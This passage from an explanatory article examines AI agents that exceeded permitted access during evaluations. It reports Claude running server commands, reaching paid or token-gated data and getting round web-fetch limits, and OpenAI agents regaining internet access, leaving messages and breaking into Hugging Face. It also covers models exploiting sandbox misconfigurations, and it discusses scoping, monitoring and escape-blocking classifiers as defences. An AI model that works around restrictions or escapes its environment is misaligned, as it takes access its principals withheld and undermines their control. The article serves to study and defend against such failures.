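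| Ran commands on a server | Failed boundary | Access only to sites on an approved list | It couldn't use other sites, even harmless ones |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | Failed boundary | Access only to free sources and any the company had paid for | Less data, or the price of access |
| Got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages | Failed boundary | None, since the limits were already in place | None |

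In the case of the police tip, Anthropic could have avoided most of the downside by letting Claude practise on saved copies of the pages. A list of approved sites protects the server less reliably, because it wouldn't help if the task required the site on that server.

None of these actions gave Claude lasting control, although the ones involving servers and restricted data did give it access it shouldn't have had. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task as set works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of them by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. That leaves the models with very narrow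 authority and rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

### Keeping the boundary in place

Scoping would have prevented the deleted email, AISI's incident and the mistaken form submissions, because each agent used access that its principal could have withheld. In OpenAI's incident, a narrower grant could have reduced the number of connections that needed protection, but protecting the remaining ones would still have depended on enforcement.

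Enforcement can fail even after somebody has noticed a problem. An OpenAI team saw signs of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started leaving messages again. Withdrawing a permission achieves little if the agent can get the same access back through another flaw.

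OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these evaluations. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has since added network controls intended to prevent a single compromised service from opening a way to the internet.

At Anthropic, configuration mistakes have been more of a problem than escapes. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a review of recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited incorrect settings, though none of these cases led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic now also uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task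 and alerts a person.

A company therefore has to check what an agent can reach in practice, as well as what its grant allows. AISI (2026) has adopted the principle that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For an accountant's agent, that would mean trying to open the payroll from inside the agent's workspace before it starts work, and repeating the test whenever somebody changes the software or upgrades the model.
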